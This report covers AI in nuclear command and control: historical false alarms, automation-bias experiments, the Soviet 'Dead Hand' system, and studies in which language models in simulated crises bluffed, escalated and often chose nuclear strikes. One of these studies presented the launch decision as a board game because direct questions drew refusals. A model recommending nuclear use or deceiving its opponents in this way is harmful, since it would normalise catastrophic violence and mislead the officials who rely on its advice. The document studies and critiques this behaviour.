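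China is still developing its early-warning system, so it could build in machine learning from the start, whereas much American equipment is too old to run it. Specialists on China at the workshop said its armed forces are moving towards "intelligent" warfare under an increasingly centralised command, though little public information exists. Xi Jinping, who has concentrated power in himself, would have to be willing to trust a machine's judgement. Each country assumes that the other is combining AI with nuclear weapons. Participants feared that a government might go further and assume that a rival had connected its sensors directly to its missiles.

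### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American warning centre in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, learned that none of them had detected a launch, and dismissed the alarm within minutes, though fighter planes had already taken off. An automated system would have caught the mistake if it had compared the display with the raw sensor data, but one that took its data from the same computer as the display would have received realistic attack data and probably confirmed the alarm.

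On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in a communications computer made displays at two American command posts show incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers became suspicious because the number of missiles kept changing without any pattern and the sensors showed nothing. This is the easiest of the four errors to prevent with automation, because a simple check for corrupted messages would have been enough, without machine learning.

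On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Its sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, later recalled that the alert had the "highest" confidence level. A siren sounded and a large red screen flashed "launch". Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, point out that such displays get people's attention but can make them more likely to trust the machine. Petrov knew that the system was new, had no confirmation from ground radar, and thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He reported a malfunction. An automated system that used only the satellite data would have passed on the alarm. To do as well as Petrov, it would have needed the radar data and some model of how an enemy would attack.

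On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket off the coast of Norway that looked like an American submarine-launched missile. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had notified the Russian government, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin before further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Software with access to the launch notice could have identified the rocket in seconds, but without the notice, a program trained on earlier rockets and missiles might well have made the same mistake as the operators.

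The last two cases show a weakness that machine learning could make worse, because machine-learning systems often do badly on inputs unlike their training data. Developers of a warning system can use data from test launches, space launches and simulated attacks, but no one has data from a real nuclear missile attack, and simulations include only events that their designers thought of. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that this lack of data, combined with the opacity of machine learning, could lead to errors that would be less likely in a system with written rules. Written rules do not prevent all errors either, since the Soviet system that failed in 1983 did not use modern machine learning.

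People caught the error in all four cases, but this is only partly reassuring. A missed error might have led to nuclear war, so a record of false alarms that ended safely cannot show how often people would fail to catch one.

### What an alarm is worth

Real attacks are so rare that even an excellent detector would raise mostly false alarms. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how large the effect is. Suppose a detector examines suspicious events, such as sudden flashes of heat, and is 99.9 per cent accurate, meaning it flags 999 out of 1,000 real attacks and wrongly flags 1 out of 1,000 harmless events. Suppose also that one event in a million is a real attack, a figure invented for this example because nobody knows the true rate.

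A million events would then include one attack, which the detector would almost certainly flag, and 999,999 harmless events, of which it would flag about 1,000. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real:

P(attack given an alarm) = (0.999 × 0.000001) / (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

An officer who hears that the detector is 99.9 per cent accurate might think there is a 99.9 per cent chance of an attack, when the real chance is 0.1 per cent.

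A second sensor helps greatly if it works differently from the first, as radar does from an infrared satellite. If it is equally accurate, it will wrongly confirm only about one of the 1,000 false alarms. That leaves one false alarm for each real attack, so the chance of an attack rises to 50 per cent when both sensors give the alarm. If a third such sensor also gave the alarm, the chance would rise to 99.9 per cent.

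This works only if the sensors fail independently. Two sensors that send their data through the same computer may both report a false attack when that computer fails, much as a single faulty data feed misled several command posts in 1980. If the second sensor repeated one in ten of the first one's false alarms, there would be 100 false double alarms for each real attack, and the chance that a double alarm meant a real attack would be only 1 per cent.

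| Evidence | Chance of an attack if 1 event in a million is real | Chance of an attack if 1 event in 1,000 is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives the alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| A second, independent sensor confirms it | 50% | 99.9% |
| A second sensor confirms it but shares one in ten of the first one's false alarms | 1% | 91% |
| A second, independent sensor should see the attack but does not | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

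The right-hand column might apply when two nuclear-armed states are already fighting each other. The equipment is the same, but there is an even chance that a single alarm signals a real attack. Leaders would be right to take an alarm more seriously, so any given fault is more dangerous in a crisis than in peacetime.

Software that combines data can help with this problem or make it worse. If it records where each reading came from, it can do this arithmetic almost instantly. If it reduces everything to a single threat score, officers may not be able to tell whether two sensors agree or one fault has appeared twice. CNAS lists three main factors in how risky an AI system is: the role of humans, whether AI gives the advantage to attackers or defenders, and the extent to which the system becomes a single point of failure.

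### Time for judgement

If AI reduced the time needed to assess a warning from four minutes to one, a president who had ten minutes to decide would have thirteen. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop liked this idea. Others thought the president could end up with less time, because quick analysis encourages quick decisions and speeds up the whole conflict. The president would gain no time if commanders came to expect an answer three minutes sooner.

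Schwartz and Horowitz compare the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a nuclear strike could not be undone. The trading programs could buy and sell without human approval. As far as the public knows, no state lets a program launch nuclear weapons that way, so a human decision would interrupt any similar spiral. How much protection this gives depends on whether the human is willing to overrule the machine.

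### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, has already led to deaths in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, count two Patriot accidents that year, with three deaths in all. They blame faulty identification combined with an established habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

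People can also trust machines too little. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, use military advice from AI. Participants had to decide whether a plane belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds, each with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden plane. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and the adviser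 had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

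The result is weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears. Changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, and these rates combine good and bad advice. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so taking advice was often sensible.

In a newer study that separated good AI advice from bad, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against what they saw, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. When the advice in these rounds was wrong, the estimates are about 8 per cent and 18 per cent, after adjusting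 for differences such as performance in the practice rounds. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whereas the public hardly distinguished between them.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds. This figure probably overstates their distrust of AI. The analysis covers about as many rounds as one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, so the 45 per cent seems to include people who already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change their answer.

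The cadets' results suggest, but don't prove, that training can reduce automation bias. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Identifying planes in a survey is very different from judging a missile warning when millions of lives are at stake. The experiment did not test whether people overlook a danger because a machine gives no warning. A survey that took a median of 12 minutes also could not show what happens after years of working with a system that is nearly always right. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer in missile warning might work with an excellent system for a whole career before it made its first serious mistake.

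### Perimeter and automated threats

The Soviet Union came closest to automating a nuclear launch. Schwartz and Horowitz explain how its system, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand", worked:

1. Once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, earthquake and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
2. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
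3. If the link was dead, it treated the leaders as dead too, and transferred the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

The last decision therefore belonged to a person, although *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes the system as automatic. Former Soviet officers have said that leaders were supposed to turn it on only in a crisis. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green note that some former officials claim it never entered service. However, a commander of Russia's missile forces said in a 2011 newspaper interview that it existed and was on duty. It may still be active in some form.

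Perimeter was in one way safer than launch on warning, because it waited for explosions, which are harder to misidentify than a flash of heat. It could also let leaders wait to find out whether an alarm was real, if they were confident that someone would retaliate even after their deaths. But a single accidental explosion and a communications failure during a crisis could have left a relatively junior officer to decide whether to start a nuclear war.

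The Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it can't have done much to frighten an enemy. Schwartz and Horowitz examined what would happen if a state announced such a system. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would also destroy the state that made it. Fear of retaliation wouldn't stop a computer from launching, so handing it the decision could make the threat more believable, just as a driver in a game of chicken can show that he won't swerve by throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

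They tested this with two samples of the British public, of 800 and about 1,060 people, and with 117 members of the British Parliament. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect a NATO attack.

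In the first public sample, automation raised the perceived chance of a Russian nuclear strike by about 12 percentage points. The share of people who strongly opposed defying the threat rose from 11 to 20 per cent. People also thought an accidental launch was more likely. People in the second sample read a milder description of the automated system, which did not say that a computer would make the final decision. They also found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on their willingness to defy it was too small to distinguish from chance.

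The members of Parliament reacted differently. They put the chance of a Russian strike at about 39 per cent in both versions, but were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less certain of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have found backing down easier to justify to voters.

These results show that a state might gain from automating a nuclear threat, but the advantage is uncertain. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemy of that and accept the risk of an accident. Still, *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks article by Schwartz and Horowitz, notes that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American dead hand, to deter an attack rather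 than to coerce anyone. Lowther and McGiffin argue that new weapons could leave leaders too little time to respond to an attack.

### The case for AI in missile warning

AI might also make nuclear war less likely, and the strongest argument for this is that it could improve warning systems. Software can check every message for corruption, compare a radar track with thousands of known space launches, and look for a launch notice that nobody has forwarded. Such checks could have prevented the alarm of 1980 and perhaps those of 1979 and 1995. Schwartz and Horowitz write that optimists about automation cite better processing of warning data, as well as AI that searches for weaknesses in a country's own command system. They also write that better processing would help less against an enemy with a small arsenal, because there would be less data to process.

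Leaders in a crisis may see what they expect to see, and stress makes this worse. Clingendael Spectator's *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday* argues for designing systems in which humans and AI correct each other's biases, but putting humans and AI together doesn't automatically achieve this. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) warns that AI advice introduces new biases that can affect human reasoning.

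A better filter could increase the danger if people relied on it too much. Suppose AI eliminated nine out of ten false alarms. The risk of a mistaken launch would still rise if officers and leaders became more than ten times as likely to believe those that remained. No published experiment has measured this effect in missile warning, so it is unclear whether a better filter would raise or lower the risk overall.

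The balance of benefits and risks looks better if AI can cast doubt on an alarm but cannot raise one. A mistake by such a system might still delay the response to a real attack and lead to the loss of missiles in their silos. But a country with submarines at sea could still retaliate, whereas it could not undo a launch in response to a false alarm. The Federation of American Scientists reports broad agreement among the workshop's participants that AI is most useful where the stakes are low, real data exist and people have time to check the results. The final minutes of a missile warning meet none of these conditions.

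Governments can also give leaders more time to decide without using AI, for example by giving up launch on warning or by making command posts and communications more likely to survive an attack. The Federation of American Scientists recommends rigorously comparing AI with such alternatives before the United States adds more AI to nuclear command. As of mid-2025, the US government had no known method for doing so.

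## What language models recommend in nuclear crises

A language model could affect what a government does in a nuclear crisis, whereas missile-warning software judges whether a signal is an attack. Language models are AI systems trained on text that can answer questions and plan or act through software. A staff officer might ask one to draft military options, predict an enemy's reply or summarise intelligence for a commander. The US Defense Department was already testing five language models for military planning in 2023.

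Researchers have since tested many models in imaginary crises to see how readily they choose force. The results depend heavily on the set-up. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers in one experiment and in at least 93 per cent of its runs in another.

### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight imaginary countries over 14 days, with the same language model making the decisions for all eight. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack.

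All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when the simulation began peacefully. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have escalated less.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human experts with language models in a different crisis, a confrontation between the United States and China near Taiwan. The 214 national security experts formed 48 teams and played advisers to the American president. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. They then learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and recommended what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams playing the same game.

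GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. The simulated advisers hardly argued with one another, and describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A government that replaced a group of advisers with a model would therefore lose much of the disagreement that makes a group useful. The game had no nuclear options, so it does not compare models with experts on nuclear use.

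### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

The experiment that attracted the most public attention came from King's College London in February 2026. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

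On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intended action and separately chose its real one, so it could bluff. Each side had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population, and neither could see the other's choice before making its own. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game.

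In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use, and in 16 (76 per cent) at least one side reached the level of strategic threats. In the remaining game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns, and neither went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

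| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use probably need correcting. Payne counted every option from a limited nuclear strike upwards, but two of the higher options are only threats to attack cities. A side that made such a threat without firing anything would still count as having used tactical weapons, so the share of games with actual nuclear use could be lower than 95 per cent.

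All-out strategic war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. Gemini did so on the fourth turn of a game in which each side had been told that the other was about to strike. The other two cases resulted from a rule that Payne added to simulate accidents. Whenever a side chose a nuclear option, even signalling, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an option one to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in another, and the rule turned both into attacks on the enemy's population. Payne explains this, but his table counts both wars in GPT-5.2's total.

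*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the simulated accidents could only make a choice more violent. Real accidents can also weaken an action, for example when an order fails to arrive. Accidents occurred 46 times in the 21 games, so they could have changed the course of many of them. In the two strategic wars, the game ended before either side could explain or respond to the accident.

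Payne also found it alarming that no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The most conciliatory choice any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of decisions. The scoring may partly explain this, because a side that conceded would usually lose territory to a more aggressive opponent, and the rules offered no reward for peace.

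### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. If neither side had reached a five-point lead by then, the one with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six out of eight when there was one. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Claude did worse with a deadline, going from six wins and no losses to two wins and four losses.

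In one game, the two sides were competing for mineral deposits, and the side with more territory after turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. Its written reasoning described nuclear use as extremely dangerous and the alternative as "certain strategic defeat". The model ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards a model for answers people prefer. On this view, the training makes a model reluctant to escalate, but enough pressure can overcome that. The earlier experiment offers some support for this explanation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, point out that GPT-4-Base, the only model in that experiment without this training, escalated more than the others. Payne could not test the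 explanation directly because he had no access to OpenAI's training records.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from the deadlines, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. In one, each side was told that its opponent might launch a nuclear attack within hours and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat would destroy the country's independence and "all options must be considered". Models might have escalated in these scenarios even without a time limit.

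Payne acknowledges he cannot fully separate the two effects. He mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when the game did not enforce the deadline. This supports his explanation, but his description of the 21 games includes no such round. A better test would run the same scenarios many times with and without a time limit. This matters because a president responding to a missile warning would have very little time, and a model that seemed cautious in tests without a deadline might not stay cautious.

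### What the headlines left out

News coverage made the results sound more general than they were. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) at least quoted Payne's remark that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". New Scientist's headline was that AIs "can't stop recommending nuclear strikes", but a game counted towards the 95 per cent if either side made a single nuclear choice. According to the LessWrong critique, even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or further escalation in at most 11 per cent of its actions.

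King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, gave the same 95 and 76 per cent as the paper, but Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reported about 75 per cent for tactical use and about half for strategic threats. Live Science's figures are close to the averages of the three models' separate rates and may have been derived from them.

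Payne's popular account contains a similar slip. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), he writes that opponents backed down only 25 per cent of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons. In the paper, that figure covers all nuclear actions, including signalling. For tactical use and above, the paper gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) in another. All three figures suggest that nuclear escalation rarely made an opponent retreat, but there were few cases.

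Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, say Payne qualified his claims more carefully than most headlines suggest. He says he is worried about models that advise human strategists and influence their discussions. That is a more realistic concern than a model that can launch nuclear weapons itself, but his games did not test it because they included no humans to advise.

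### Asking for advice

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the advice models give. The researchers, from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and asked models to recommend one course of action in each. Of these scenarios, 76 were about escalation in a crisis or war. The rest were about arms control, whether a state should build nuclear weapons, and how strongly it should act against another state's nuclear programme.

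They varied the country the model was advising and, in some versions, added sentences that increased the pressure. This produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threatening nuclear force, not using it. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

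The answers were also inconsistent. The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, another Chinese model, the figure was 42 per cent, and more than three-quarters of its nuclear answers came from such prompts. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could keep asking until a model recommended one. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, however, since Gemini gave the same answer in all five runs more often than any other model and was also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

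The answers varied widely by country. Averaged over all eight models, the nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this variation may reflect real policy, since Pakistan openly threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In an earlier benchmark by Jensen and others, which Elbaum and Panter summarise, models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. That benchmark measured escalation in general and used different models, so both results can be right.

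Adding pressure had less effect than one might expect from Payne's games. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for both GPT-5.2 and GLM. They had no statistically significant effect on the other five models.

A model's answers about escalation also poorly predicted its answers to other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. GLM and Gemini refused in about 70 per cent of their answers. Yet every model advised against building nuclear weapons at least 99 per cent of the time.

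Some of the models' apparent hostility to arms control probably came from the multiple-choice format. Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of the questions and let models write their own recommendation if they disliked the options. The models did so in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The original question had allowed only cooperation or refusal. In the escalation scenarios, models wrote their own recommendation in only 12 of 64 answers.

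### The language of the prompt

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models were less willing to recommend launching nuclear weapons when the prompt was in Japanese. Nine models advised an imaginary country, Alpha, in the last round of a game against its rival, Beta. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. A launch would destroy Beta and win the game immediately, and Beta could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics.

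Touchent varied whether Alpha was losing, level or already winning, and ran each version 30 times in each of four languages. The table shows how often four of the models launched, first in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
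| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. Language affected only models that already held back in some of the English versions. In French, Claude Sonnet also stopped launching when Alpha was winning, but Gemini 3.1 Pro launched every time.

A further test with Claude Sonnet, in the version where Alpha was winning, varied the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when both were English, in 37 per cent when the prompt was English but told it to reason in Japanese, and in 80 per cent when the prompt was Japanese and the reasoning English. The language of the reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the prompt. But the instruction to write out all its analysis in English had raised the launch rate from 40 to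 93 per cent, so a seemingly harmless change in wording had almost as large an effect as switching the reasoning to Japanese.

Claude's reasoning in Japanese referred much more often to moral duty and the deaths of civilians. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, and points to everyday Japanese words for people and objects that survived the atomic bombs. This is plausible but hard to check without access to the training data. Claude also translated the prompts, which could have changed their tone, but that would not explain the result when the prompt was in English and the reasoning was in Japanese.

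The finding has limited practical value for now. Touchent tested models only in English, French, Japanese and Brazilian Portuguese, so the results do not show how models would advise officials working in Russian or Chinese, the languages of two of the three largest nuclear powers.

### Reducing escalation

Elbaum and Panter tried simpler ways of making a model less aggressive. They repeated the peaceful version of Rivera's simulation with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training, and scored each action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. They then changed either the wording of the prompt or the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

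| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Ask the model to balance its goals against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The last change added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, and nuclear attacks disappeared. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested only one model, with ten simulations for each change, and nuclear attacks had already been rare before the changes.

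Lowering a model's temperature makes its most likely answer more frequent, so a model that usually recommends a strike would recommend it even more often. The scores did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that always recommended retreat would score very well, though governments might stop listening to it.

The larger problem is that an official can just as easily change the prompt in the other direction. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory had AI players manage a border dispute between two nuclear powers in a wargame. The players set their own goals and could describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms,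 the game led to nuclear war.

### From games to real crises

League and Dawson suspect that escalation may come from the goals researchers give to models rather than a built-in preference for force. They do not claim to have shown this, because they ran each version only a few times and their game differed from Payne's in more than one way. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, varying its goals and whether it chooses from fixed options or moves freely. Panda and Reddie offer another explanation. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also tend to exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it.

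Both explanations may be partly right, but the results for GPT-5.2 support the idea that the design of the game matters a great deal. When three groups tested this model, its use of nuclear weapons ranged from almost never to almost always.

| Experiment | Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
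| Payne, without a deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Hold more territory after 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Win against an enemy that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

Payne's figures count whole games and include strategic threats, so they are not directly comparable with the others. A model that had a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 20 per cent of 11-turn games, the average length of those with a deadline:

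1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.20

Repeated chances could therefore account for the 17 per cent in Payne's longer games without a deadline, but not for the 100 per cent in those with a deadline. The scenarios and rules are a more likely explanation.

The rules in both Payne's and Touchent's games made nuclear weapons more useful than they would be in reality. In Touchent's game, a nuclear strike was the surest way to win and carried no penalty. In Payne's, a side that launched one lost military forces, but the scoring did not count civilian deaths. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so one side could destroy the other's cities and win. A real attacker would have to expect retaliation from submarines and other surviving weapons. Payne's scoring also gave threats against cities their full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, the opposite of what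 a government trying to avoid nuclear war would want.

Another strategy game shows that the rules can affect how often models win by nuclear means. In *Age of LLM* (2026), two models compete with incomplete information about each other and can win in several ways, including a nuclear victory. All 18 matches under the early rules, which made conventional conquest harder, ended in a nuclear victory. Under the later rules, 28 out of 36 matches (78 per cent) did, while four ended in conquest, three through an ultimatum and one in peace. These tests included recent models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, so newer models are not necessarily more restrained in games of this kind. But a model that wins what the designers call a "nuclear" victory is not making a recommendation to a real government.

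Models may also behave differently because they are playing a role. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. The high launch rates therefore come from a format that avoided those refusals. Rivera and colleagues instead told models that their actions would have real-world consequences, though a model might still treat the situation as fiction. In another of League and Dawson's games, set in the Napoleonic Wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier, which looks more like repeating history than reasoning about the situation.

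None of the three nuclear experiments with GPT-5.2 included human players for comparison. Payne calls his rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but leaders in real crises knew that millions of people could die. People in wargames do not face that danger either, and League and Dawson note that games push human players towards action too. Researchers would need experts to play the same games under the same rules to find out whether models are more aggressive than people. Jensen and colleagues left out human answers partly because experts disagree so much that the study would have needed a large and varied group of them, but they recommend collecting such answers in future.

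Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide evidence about models, but not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes the games as useful for exploring possible routes to escalation, as long as nobody treats them as predictions. Even as evidence about models, the results go out of date quickly. AI companies have already released successors to the models Payne tested, as he expected.

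These experiments measure what a model chooses, but the danger depends on what people do with its advice. Rivera and colleagues think models are more likely for now to advise leaders than to act on their own. A leader can reject a recommendation, though automation bias could make this less likely. Advice could also have an effect even if no one follows it exactly. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that readily suggests nuclear threats could make them seem more normal.

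To estimate how much this raises the chance of war, researchers would have to compare the decisions officials make in the same crisis with and without a language model's advice. The experiments described here did not make that comparison, since Lamparth's experts had no advice from a model and the nuclear games had no human players.

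## How AI could tempt a state to strike first

AI could help start a nuclear war even if it made no mistakes and gave no bad advice. If it let one state find nearly all of another's nuclear weapons, the first state's leaders might decide in a crisis that destroying them was less dangerous than waiting. Leaders might also attack a rival's AI programme because they feared the rival was about to build a system that would let it dominate everyone else.

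### Finding hidden weapons

A government that is sure it could retaliate after any attack can wait rather than strike first. *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 article by Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examines whether AI could remove that certainty. They explained their reasoning in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, disable the command network that would order retaliation, or shoot down whatever the rival managed to launch.

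This worry is older than today's AI. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and repeated the warning 17 years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. They made the technical case in their 2017 article *The New Era of Counterforce*. States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press argued that more accurate missiles were defeating hardening and that better sensors were making weapons harder to hide. In the 2018 RAND paper *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn considered AI that could track mobile missiles. They warned that a rival's beliefs about such a system could matter as much as the system's real abilities.

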